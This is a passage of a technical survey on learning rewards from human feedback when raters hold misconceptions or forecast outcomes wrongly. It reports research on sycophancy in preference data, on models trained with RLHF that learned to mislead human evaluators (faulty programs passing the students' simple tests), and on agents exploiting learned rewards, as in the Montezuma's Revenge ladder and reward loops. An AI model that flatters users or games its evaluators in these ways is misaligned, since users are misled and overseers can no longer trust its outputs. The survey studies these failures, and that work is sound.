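Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, on 23 features. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred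 by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception to an answer that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the researchers classed as harder. One misconception in the hardest group, that a moving object eventually stops unless a force acts on it, is close to the impetus theory.

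This experiment provides only limited evidence about raters' own misconceptions. The imagined user held the false belief, and the researchers did not ask whether the crowdworkers shared it. They also told the crowdworkers not to look anything up. A crowdworker who chose the false answer may have already believed it, or may have known nothing about the subject and found the argument convincing. The difficulty scale can't distinguish between these explanations, because it was based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true.

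More recently, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrowed the original finding in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In HH-RLHF and two other datasets, they used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader matched people's judgments in about 92% of test cases. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

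| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

So part of what Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may be a sensible preference for answers that agree with correct statements. The Chatbot Arena results fit better with the more worrying explanation that people like to see their own views confirmed. Its raters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions, and they strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in the models that wrote the answers and the instructions that raters received, and moral claims are not beliefs about how a physical system works.

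Some experiments have studied people who hold the belief in question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises work in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters may endorse answers that fit their beliefs because of egocentric bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on one's own point of view. This is plausible, but people may also enjoy agreement when they doubt the answer, so a high rating for a false answer does not by itself show that the rater thought it was true.

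### What training does with a weak preference

Even a slight preference for agreement could matter, because training can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that score highly. A standard way of training on preferences shows how strong this could be. It raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original policy, $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy satisfies

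$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\lambda}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two possible answers and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. If agreement were the only thing that distinguished the answers, a reward model would fit this ratio with a reward gap of 0.355. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training would then multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{3.55}$, or about 35. A model that had agreed half the time would end up agreeing 97% of the time.

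Real answers differ in many other ways, including truthfulness, and the measured effects are much smaller. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open language models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. The stage that used preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' sycophancy scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Much of their sycophancy therefore came from earlier stages, in which models imitate text and example answers, so a chatbot's sycophancy is weak evidence about what its raters believed.

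### Raters who mispredict the result

Raters can also approve work because they fail to foresee how it will turn out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. The share of wrong answers about the passages that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

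Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the researchers had trained the model to pass the two simplest tests available, after a pilot study in which people wrote only two or three simple tests per program. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students tried.

The students, who had ten minutes for each program, may have run out of time or lacked the skill to write harder tests. They may also have falsely believed that a program that passes a few simple tests is almost certainly correct. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare more and less skilled evaluators, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

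*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured how wrong forecasts affect ratings by asking people for a rating both before and after they learned the outcome. In the study, 200 people used a chatbot to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the rest used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model supplied both sets of training ratings.

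| Chatbot trained on | Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Average rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People gave both chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, although one served them far worse. A developer relying on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one.

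However, these shoppers could be misled without having any misconception, because they could not see the products' features. When a chatbot falsely claimed that a television had 8K resolution, they had good reason to believe it. Buyers learned the truth as soon as they saw whether the product met the requirement. Seeing the outcome may not correct a misconception. A valve theorist whose chatbot advises turning the thermostat to 28 will find that the house gets warm, and may rate the advice just as highly afterwards.

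### False belief, haste or ignorance

The same wrong rating can come from a misconception, too little time or missing knowledge. It may also come from someone who has no real opinion and picks an answer because the form requires one. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Reason for the wrong rating | If the rater has more time | If the rater can check evidence | If researchers ask about the belief separately |
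|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Fewer errors | Little change without time to read it | The rater gives the right answer |
| Missing knowledge | Little change | Fewer errors | The rater guesses or doesn't know |
| Misconception | Little change | Fewer errors if the rater accepts the evidence | The rater makes the same error |
| No settled opinion | Little change | Depends on the question | Answers vary from one occasion to the next |

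Haste and a misconception can also cause errors together. If haste brings back a false belief that a trained rater normally suppresses, extra time would reduce the errors even though a misconception caused them.

Some wrong ratings come from missing knowledge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judging whether statements were factual averaged 73.3% accuracy when an AI assistant gave them search results and selected evidence, significantly better than with no help. Showing them the assistant's verdict and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. The remaining errors could reflect misconceptions, or the statements may have been hard to check.

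Raters can also err in the same direction without sharing a misconception. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency was biased in one direction in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and changed average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could also push many raters' choices the same way. In both cases, adding raters would not average out the errors, and teaching raters correct facts about the world would not remove them.

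The cliff-walking trial separates the effect of belief from the effects of time and expertise better than any of the language-model studies. Random assignment made the two groups similar in ability, both groups played under the same conditions, and the researchers measured the belief they had tried to change. The driving study also used random assignment, but measured beliefs less directly. The language-model studies by Sharma, Wen and Liang, each with colleagues, did not measure what raters believed about the subject before they rated the answers, so none of the three can isolate the effect of a misconception.

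An experiment combining the two approaches would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask raters whether a puck sliding on frictionless ice would slow down, then days later show them a correct and an incorrect chatbot answer about moving objects. They would randomly vary how long raters had and whether they could consult a textbook. If raters who had said the puck would slow down kept choosing the incorrect answer even with plenty of time, while the others did not, a misconception would be the best explanation.

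## When feedback rewards the steps people believe will work

Raters often compare clips that stop before the outcome is clear, so they have to guess how each would end. The cliff-walking trial showed that such guesses affect people's feedback. The usual method of learning from comparisons doesn't account for these guesses, so it can treat a step that raters expect to be useful as something they want for its own sake.

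### Clips that end too early

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the usual method. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and an agent then learned to collect as much of that reward as possible. The method assumes noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, and scores each clip by the sum of the rewards for its $T$ steps:

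$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Nothing that might happen after the clip counts.

The researchers instructed raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. But in Enduro, a racing game, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. A car driven at random rarely overtakes another, so this feedback helped the agent do better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own points.

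Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where ignoring the future leads to the wrong answer. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car avoids a crash by scraping along the wall. Only the scrape loses points within the clip, so the summed-reward formula ranks the car about to crash higher.

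Knox and colleagues then tested how people judge clips of a delivery van on a grid, using 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. Their alternative to the summed-reward model scores a clip by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible driving from the same starting point. On average, the regret model gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The gain is small, but a separate test found that people favoured clips that left the van in a better position, even when the difference in summed reward was held constant. The researchers had taught participants the rules and payoffs beforehand, so the study is evidence that people look ahead, but not that they have false beliefs when they do.

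### Adding the believed future

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose adding the person's forecast to the score:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \hat V(s_T)$$

where $\hat V(s_T)$ is the value the person expects from the clip's last state onwards. They call this the *bootstrapped return*. It makes no assumption that the forecast is right.

The two formulas make different predictions about the valve theorist from the thermostat example. Suppose this person compares two clips of a controller in a cold room. In the first it sets the dial to 20, in the second to 28, and both clips end a few seconds later with the room still cold. The summed rewards are equal, so the usual formula predicts that the valve theorist will choose each clip half the time. But the valve theorist expects future rewards of −6 after the first clip and −4 after the second, so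 the bootstrapped formula predicts that they will choose the second 88% of the time.

A learner that uses the bootstrapped formula can, in principle, attribute the 2-point difference to $\hat V$ rather than to the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove, under certain assumptions, that if a reward function and a value function together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips, the reward function ranks possible futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are false.

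The theorem assumes that some reward function over the observed states and actions can express what the person wants. It also assumes that the person imagines how every clip continues using the same fixed beliefs about how the world works and how the agent will act, and prefers the clip with the better imagined future. Under those beliefs, a clip's final state must stop mattering in the long run, which rules out a person who believes that one mistake ruins everything forever.

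The assumption that a rater has a single fixed picture of the world is doubtful for misconceptions that depend on how a problem is presented, such as those about falling objects. If a rater's forecasts also change with how each clip presents the problem, no single $\hat V$ describes them.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One understood the grid, and the other believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, although the researchers made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended on the same square. The simulated people also followed exactly the formula the learner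 assumed, which real people may not.

Pairs that end in the same state are especially useful because $\hat V(s_T)$ is the same for both clips and cancels out. Using only such pairs sped up learning, most of all when the simulated person's forecasts strongly influenced their choices. For the thermostat, a developer could show two clips that both end with the room at 20 degrees and the dial back at 20, so that the valve theorist's forecast would be the same for both.

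Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether people would follow a chosen formula more closely if researchers showed them the relevant quantities, trained them or reworded the question. Rewording had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings. Showing the quantities requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Training people to ignore the future would keep their false forecasts out of the data, but would also exclude their correct ones.

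### How a forecast becomes a reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what happens when people look ahead but the learner assumes they don't. They consider pairs of single-step clips that start from the same state, $s_0$, with one clip reaching $s_1$ and the other $s_1'$. Rewards here depend only on the state.

The person scores the clips as $r(s_0)+\hat V(s_1)$ and $r(s_0)+\hat V(s_1')$. The reward for the starting state cancels, so the choice depends only on the difference between the two forecasts. The learner adds up the rewards of the states shown, so it has to explain the same choice by the difference between $\hat r(s_1)$ and $\hat r(s_1')$. With unlimited data, the two differences must match:

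$$\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1') = \hat V(s_1)-\hat V(s_1')$$

If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward function equals the person's value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

The proof works for any value function, including one based on a misconception. In the thermostat example, the learned reward for a cold room is 2 points higher with the dial at 28 than with it at 20. An informed rater would expect a future worth −8 with the dial at 28 and −6 with it at 20, so the learned reward would be 2 points lower at 28. Because the misconception reverses this ranking, a controller that maximises the learned reward has an incentive to turn the dial up even if its own model of the furnace is perfect.

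Switching to the bootstrapped formula would not help by itself with this kind of data. Because $r(s_0)$ cancels, the comparisons contain no information that could separate reward from value. The developer would also need longer clips or clips with different starting points.

### Stopping one step short of the goal

Correct forecasts can cause problems too. Marklund and colleagues show this with an agent that moves among three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, and the agent has only a small chance of leaving it each time it tries. When it leaves, it reaches an *intermediate step* with a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the *goal*, which has a large reward but sends it straight back to the common state.

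Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the intermediate step and one at the goal. Each round of 102 steps earns 19 points:

$$\frac{-1+20}{102} \approx 0.186 \text{ per step}$$

No policy does better. Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the intermediate step 1 point instead of −1. Moving on then scores 21 points every 102 steps, or 0.206 per step, but staying at the intermediate step scores 1 every time. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average falls to −1, the lowest possible.

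| Reward the agent maximises | Common state | Intermediate step | Goal | Average if it keeps moving | Average if it stays at the intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.186 | −1 |
| True reward, but 1 for the intermediate step | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.206 | 1 |
| Value learned as reward | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.377 | 18.6 |

Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate step would have the same effect.

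The last row of the table shows what the learner gets from single-step comparisons by someone with entirely correct beliefs. The intermediate step is almost as valuable as the goal because its value already includes the points the agent will earn by going to the goal next. An agent that adds up value at every step therefore counts the same 20 points again each time it waits, and never has to collect them. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with this chance of leaving the common state, the failure occurs whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01. The trip is only worthwhile if the goal is worth more than 1, so the failure affects nearly every version of the example in which the agent should pursue the goal.

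With these numbers, the agent stays at the intermediate step even if the learned reward is 93% true reward and only 7% value.

Two conditions make this failure likely:

- The agent cannot often return to the states with high reward.
- The agent can often visit some other state that has high value but a reward well below average.

Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their example, but they expect it to apply more widely. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from comparisons of therapy transcripts. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then gradually for longer. Raters would probably like transcripts where a patient manages the first minute, because it is progress towards a cure. But the AI therapist may never move past the one-minute exercise, since the exercise can go on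 indefinitely while a cured patient stops coming.

Giving raters correct information about the world would solve the problem in the thermostat example but not in the therapist example. Misconceptions do make the problem worse in one respect. When raters' beliefs are correct, the agent at least waits somewhere that leads to the goal, but when they are false, it may wait somewhere that doesn't.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

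Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment as a real case. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. One trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward gave it points for being about to succeed.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took learned reward functions from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the new agents found loopholes in the reward functions, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation of this kind when feedback continued throughout training, because new comparisons could lower the predicted reward for loopholes as agents began to use them.

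The ladder example shows how an agent can treat a means as an end, but it is weak evidence that human forecasts cause this. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that counted the game's points within each clip and made no forecasts, and the reward functions in this test seem to have come from those runs. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the behavior to imprecise timing in the learned rewards. Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds, which probably made it hard to tell which moment had earned the points.

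Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in simulated robot tasks, where agents trained on 1,400 comparisons made by a program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that high reward typically follows. A learned reward can therefore include expected future reward even when the comparisons were made without looking ahead.

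The human raters hired by Ibarz and colleagues are more relevant. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit when play restarted.

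Even here, false beliefs are only one possible cause. Between 5% and 10% of the human comparisons were mistakes, which partly explains the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge. The instructions may also have contributed, since Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a guide to Breakout that listed hitting the ball as good play.

### Feedback about how good an action is

People may instead judge each action against the best one available, which applies the regret model one step at a time. The score is then the action's advantage under the best possible policy, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

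Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge this way but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then mistakes advantage for reward. If it learns the advantages exactly, the agent's choices don't suffer, because the same policies are best under the mistaken reward and the true one. Under the mistaken reward, the highest total the agent can get is 0, and it gets this only by taking the best action every time.

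In the three-state example, trying to move always has an advantage of 0. Staying at the intermediate step has an advantage of −1.19, so the agent loses points each time it waits. Whether the agent reaches the goal can therefore depend on whether people reward *being* close to the goal or *getting* closer to it.

Learned advantages are never exact, though, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the reward's zero point. Adding the same number to the reward for every step changes both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. But it can change what an agent should do in a task that ends. For example, an agent that loses 1 point for each step towards a destination should hurry, but adding 2 points to every step means it earns 1 point per step and should never arrive.

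Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent would avoid finishing the task if it could earn a positive total by going round in a loop, and would try to finish if every loop had a negative total. They compared an agent that added up the learned advantages over time with one that simply took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and Knox and colleagues correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding steps after the end of the task to the clips, each with a reward of 0, moved the learned advantages closer to the correct zero point but did not fully solve the problem.

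The language models that Knox and colleagues discuss, including the original ChatGPT, largely avoided loops because their training treated each answer as a separate decision and did not add up rewards over a conversation. Treating each decision separately would also protect an agent that had learned value instead of advantage. At the intermediate step, it would compare 18.6 for staying with 19.8 for the goal and choose the goal. The protection would disappear if developers used the same learned reward to plan over many turns.

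None of this corrects a misconception. If people work out advantages from false beliefs, the action with an advantage of 0 is the one they wrongly think is best. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The learned reward is highest for moving left at the left-hand edge, so a robot that maximises it will keep pushing against the wall, even if it correctly predicts that the wall will stop it. Their bootstrapped formula does not prevent this, because a learner using it can fit the person's choices perfectly by treating the false advantages as rewards and setting every forecast to zero.

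## Which misconceptions do the most damage

Nobody has run an experiment that ranks misconceptions by how badly they mislead a learner. Theory doesn't provide a ranking either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors about a person the standard models tolerate, and even a slight error about the dynamics is not among them. By that test, the valve theory and the impetus theory are equally bad. But a developer who can afford to correct only one or two misconceptions has to choose, and five questions can guide the choice:

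- How many of the people who supply the data share the error?
- Does it change what they choose?
- Would a plausible but wrong preference explain their behaviour equally well?
- Does experience correct it?
- Will the learned reward be used where the error matters more?

Multiplying the answers makes more sense than adding them, because a very low answer to one question can cancel high answers to the others. For example, everyone who gave Kempton a clear answer about how houses lose heat was wrong, but the mistake had no measurable effect on what they did.

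### Shared errors survive pooling

Developers often collect judgments from many people in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. The mathematical argument for this goes back to Condorcet in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, if people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

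The same arithmetic works in reverse. Suppose 101 raters judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of being wrong because of the same misconception. The majority is wrong if at least 51 of them are:

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

| Chance that each rater is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
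| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that pooling doesn't remove a consistent shift in one direction, even when raters' errors are independent. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority, a common form of quality control, would make things worse here because it would first remove the raters who were right.

Most reward learners fit probabilities instead of counting votes, but the result is similar. With $\beta = 1$, if 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the learner gives it a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than the right one. Adding raters only makes this estimate more precise. Training can then amplify the gap, as it can amplify a slight preference for agreement.

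A misconception affects the learner even when only a minority of raters hold it. The learner favours the right answer by 2.94 if 5% of raters are wrong, but by only 0.41 if 40% are. With the smaller margin, it would too readily choose a wrong answer that has something else people like, such as a friendly tone.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated shared errors in the training of a small language model. They used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one, and varied how often the labels favoured the biased answer. The model was right 42.4% of the time before training and 47.9% after training on equal numbers of correct and biased labels, but only 1.8% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one. Lowering $\beta$ to as little as 0.1, which treats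 all raters as less reliable, did not prevent this. The labels were artificial, and many of the biases, such as reluctance to abandon a failing investment, are not false beliefs about how the world works. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to give the wrong answer almost every time when only three-quarters of its labels favour it.

Average accuracy can hide shared errors. The Stanford entry notes that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong in particular misleading circumstances, which affect everyone at once. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of meeting circumstances in which each member is more likely wrong than right. Suppose 30% of questions use a kind of diagram that misleads 60% of raters, while 10% of raters get each of the other questions wrong. Raters are then wrong 25% of the time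 on average. A developer who knew only that figure would expect a majority vote of 101 raters to be almost never wrong, but it would be wrong on about 29% of the questions, more often than a single rater.

Surveys of the general public may also understate how common a misconception is among the people who rate answers about it. Someone who asks a chatbot how high to set the thermostat to heat the house faster almost certainly holds the valve theory, and the same person may rate the answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that raters favour agreement more strongly when they judge answers to their own prompts.

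### Errors that look like preferences

Even a widely shared error does no harm unless it changes someone's choice. In the cliff-walking trial, Shaheen and colleagues gave people beliefs different enough to change which route looked best, but a smaller difference might not have.

If a false belief does change the choice, the learner has to infer why the person made it, weighing each explanation by how well it fits and how likely it was to begin with. Suppose the learner gives the misconception a starting probability of 10%, and a preference the person doesn't hold would explain the behaviour equally well. If that preference is common, with a starting probability of 30%, the misconception ends up with 25% of their combined probability. If the preference is very rare, at 0.1%, the misconception gets 99%.

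Errors about savings are more dangerous than errors about falling balls because a learner is more likely to mistake them for preferences. Many people really are impatient, so a learner will readily infer that someone who didn't save was impatient. Hardly anyone places a bucket intending to miss the ball, so a learner that allows for mistakes at all will treat a miss as a likely mistake.

In some cases, an observer can't detect a misconception no matter how many choices they watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive results. Suppose a treatment works half the time, but a patient counts 40% of its failures as successes. This patient will choose treatments exactly as someone who perceives results accurately would if the treatment worked 70% of the time. An observer who sees the choices but not the results can never tell the two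 patients apart.

### Errors that last, and errors that grow

A developer can reduce the damage from a misconception by recruiting people with more practice, but only if experience corrects it. Otherwise, the experts' demonstrations will contain the error too. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes how a false causal belief can last indefinitely if acting on it produces results that fit it, as happens with the printer worker.

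People can also keep choosing a worse option despite evidence against it. Biechy and colleagues model someone who overlooks more failures the more confident they are. In one example that satisfies the model's assumptions, a person who expects success half the time notices a quarter of failures, and a person who expects it nine times in ten notices only 1%. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has a nonzero chance of choosing an inferior option forever. The theorem does not show how large that chance is, and real people may well notice more of their failures than in this example.

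Finally, the damage depends on where the learned reward will be used. The learner's estimate of the saver's impatience, for example, was nearly right over five years but far too high over thirty. A bank that used the five-year estimate to sell other five-year accounts would lose little, but a pension adviser who used thirty-year choices to estimate how much a client values old age could do serious harm. Errors about probabilities also matter more as the stakes rise, as with the courier's parcels.

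### Experiments that compare errors

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, came closest to a ranking. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and measured how well a learner could infer their rewards. Two of the eight were false beliefs about the dynamics. One was optimism, and the other was a version of the illusion of control:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{T(s'\mid s,a)^{n}}{\sum_{s''} T(s''\mid s,a)^{n}}$$

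If an action works 80% of the time, a person with $n=2$ thinks it works 94% of the time. A person with $n=0.1$ underestimates their control and thinks it works only 53% of the time.

When the learner had an exact model of a person's irrationality, it could often infer the reward better from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In 20 small random environments, strong optimists were the most informative, followed by people with $n=0.1$. These were the best settings Chan and colleagues found for each kind of irrationality, and many other settings made inference worse.

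An example from a simulated ice field shows how a mistake can be informative. Two rewards lie near a hole, and falling in loses 10 points. In some positions, a rational person steps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the step doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk.

However, when the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. This mistake affected accuracy far more than the kind of irrationality did. A learner that knew the kind of irrationality but had the wrong degree often still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So the damage may depend less on the person's error than on whether the learner has even a rough model of it. The simulations did not include misconceptions about motion, accumulation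 or compound growth.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two opposite mistakes about whether a demonstrator is trying to teach. Suppose a robot must learn from watching a person whether it may walk on the grass, and the pavement is already known to be allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If the grass isn't allowed, both use the pavement.

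The robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person isn't teaching, it becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain, and it may be wrong if the person was just walking home. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker only makes the robot too cautious in its conclusions.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. With $U(H,R)$ for how well a person $H$ and a robot $R$ do together,

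$$U(H_T,R_T)\;\ge\; U(H_T,R_L)\;\ge\; U(H_L,R_L)\;\ge\; U(H_L,R_T)$$

where $H_T$ teaches and $H_L$ does not, and $R_T$ and $R_L$ are the robots that expect each of them. The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible match for the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with $R_L$ as someone who isn't teaching.

They then tested this with demonstrations from 60 people, given on a grid where tiles of three colours could be safe or dangerous. As predicted, it was worse for the robot to wrongly expect teaching than to wrongly expect none. Surprisingly, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better even with people who had been told to teach, though this difference was not significant. One likely reason is that people varied, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those told to teach.

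A similar asymmetry appears in the thermostat example. The learner that wrongly assumed the person had correct beliefs ended up almost certain of the wrong temperature. If a learner instead allows for the valve theory when the person really does want 28 degrees, it at first gives the wrong answer a 73% probability. But it becomes 88% sure of the right one just from seeing the person leave the dial alone once the room reaches 20.

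However, Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring what they want. This can happen if the model improves on actions whose meaning was already clear but gets worse at interpreting ambiguous ones.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a robot's mistakes about which options a person had. Its example is a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging. A misconception can have the same effect if it leads someone to dismiss an option as impossible.

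Freedman and colleagues simulated five classes of this mistake, with 24 cases in each. They measured *regret*, which here means the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options.

| What the learner gets wrong | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
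| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The last class is the worst because the person's choice may be the poorest of the options the learner thinks the person had, and the learner then infers the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that the learner assume people had many options, so that it leaves out fewer real ones.

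Median regret was zero in every class, so the high average of 2.059 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of about 25. With only 24 cases, that average has a standard error of about 1.3, so the explanation for the very bad cases is more convincing than the exact size of the gap.

### Seven misconceptions compared

The table below rates the seven misconceptions covered so far on the five questions and ranks them from most to least damaging. The ratings and order are judgements based on argument, because no experiment has measured all seven together. A "High" rating always means more damage.

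| False belief about | Shared by many? | Changes choices? | Looks like a preference? | Survives experience? | Matters more elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | High: nearly everyone guesses too low | Medium: it predicts saving, but so does impatience | High: looks like impatience | High: most people save for retirement only once | High: the error grows with the years |
| Accumulation | High: 84% of MIT students in the climate task | Medium: clear in tests, unproven in votes | High: looks like indifference to the future | High: results can take decades | High: small cuts may not stop a dangerous rise |
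| Delay | High: players ignored two thirds of the beer on its way | High: orders swing for months | High: looks like fear of running out | Medium: players improve with practice | Medium: the error grows with the supply line |
| The AI's own abilities | Unknown: no survey covers it | Medium: a crash video had a small effect | High: looks like caution | Medium: people can watch the AI, but updates change it | High: the trained AI may be much more or less able |
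| Contingency | Medium: strongest when the outcome is common | High: adds a useless step each time | Medium: looks like fondness for the step | High: people rarely try leaving it out | Medium: trivial for printers, serious for medicines |
| Control | Low: the direction depends on how much control people have | Medium: changes how much effort people make | Medium: looks like caring more or less about the result | Medium: regular use shows how often a button works | Medium: the error varies between control panels |
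| Motion | Medium: a third to a half on many paper problems | Medium: low in action, higher in ratings | Low: few people want to miss | Medium: practice corrects catching better than drawing | Medium: throws vary with height and speed |

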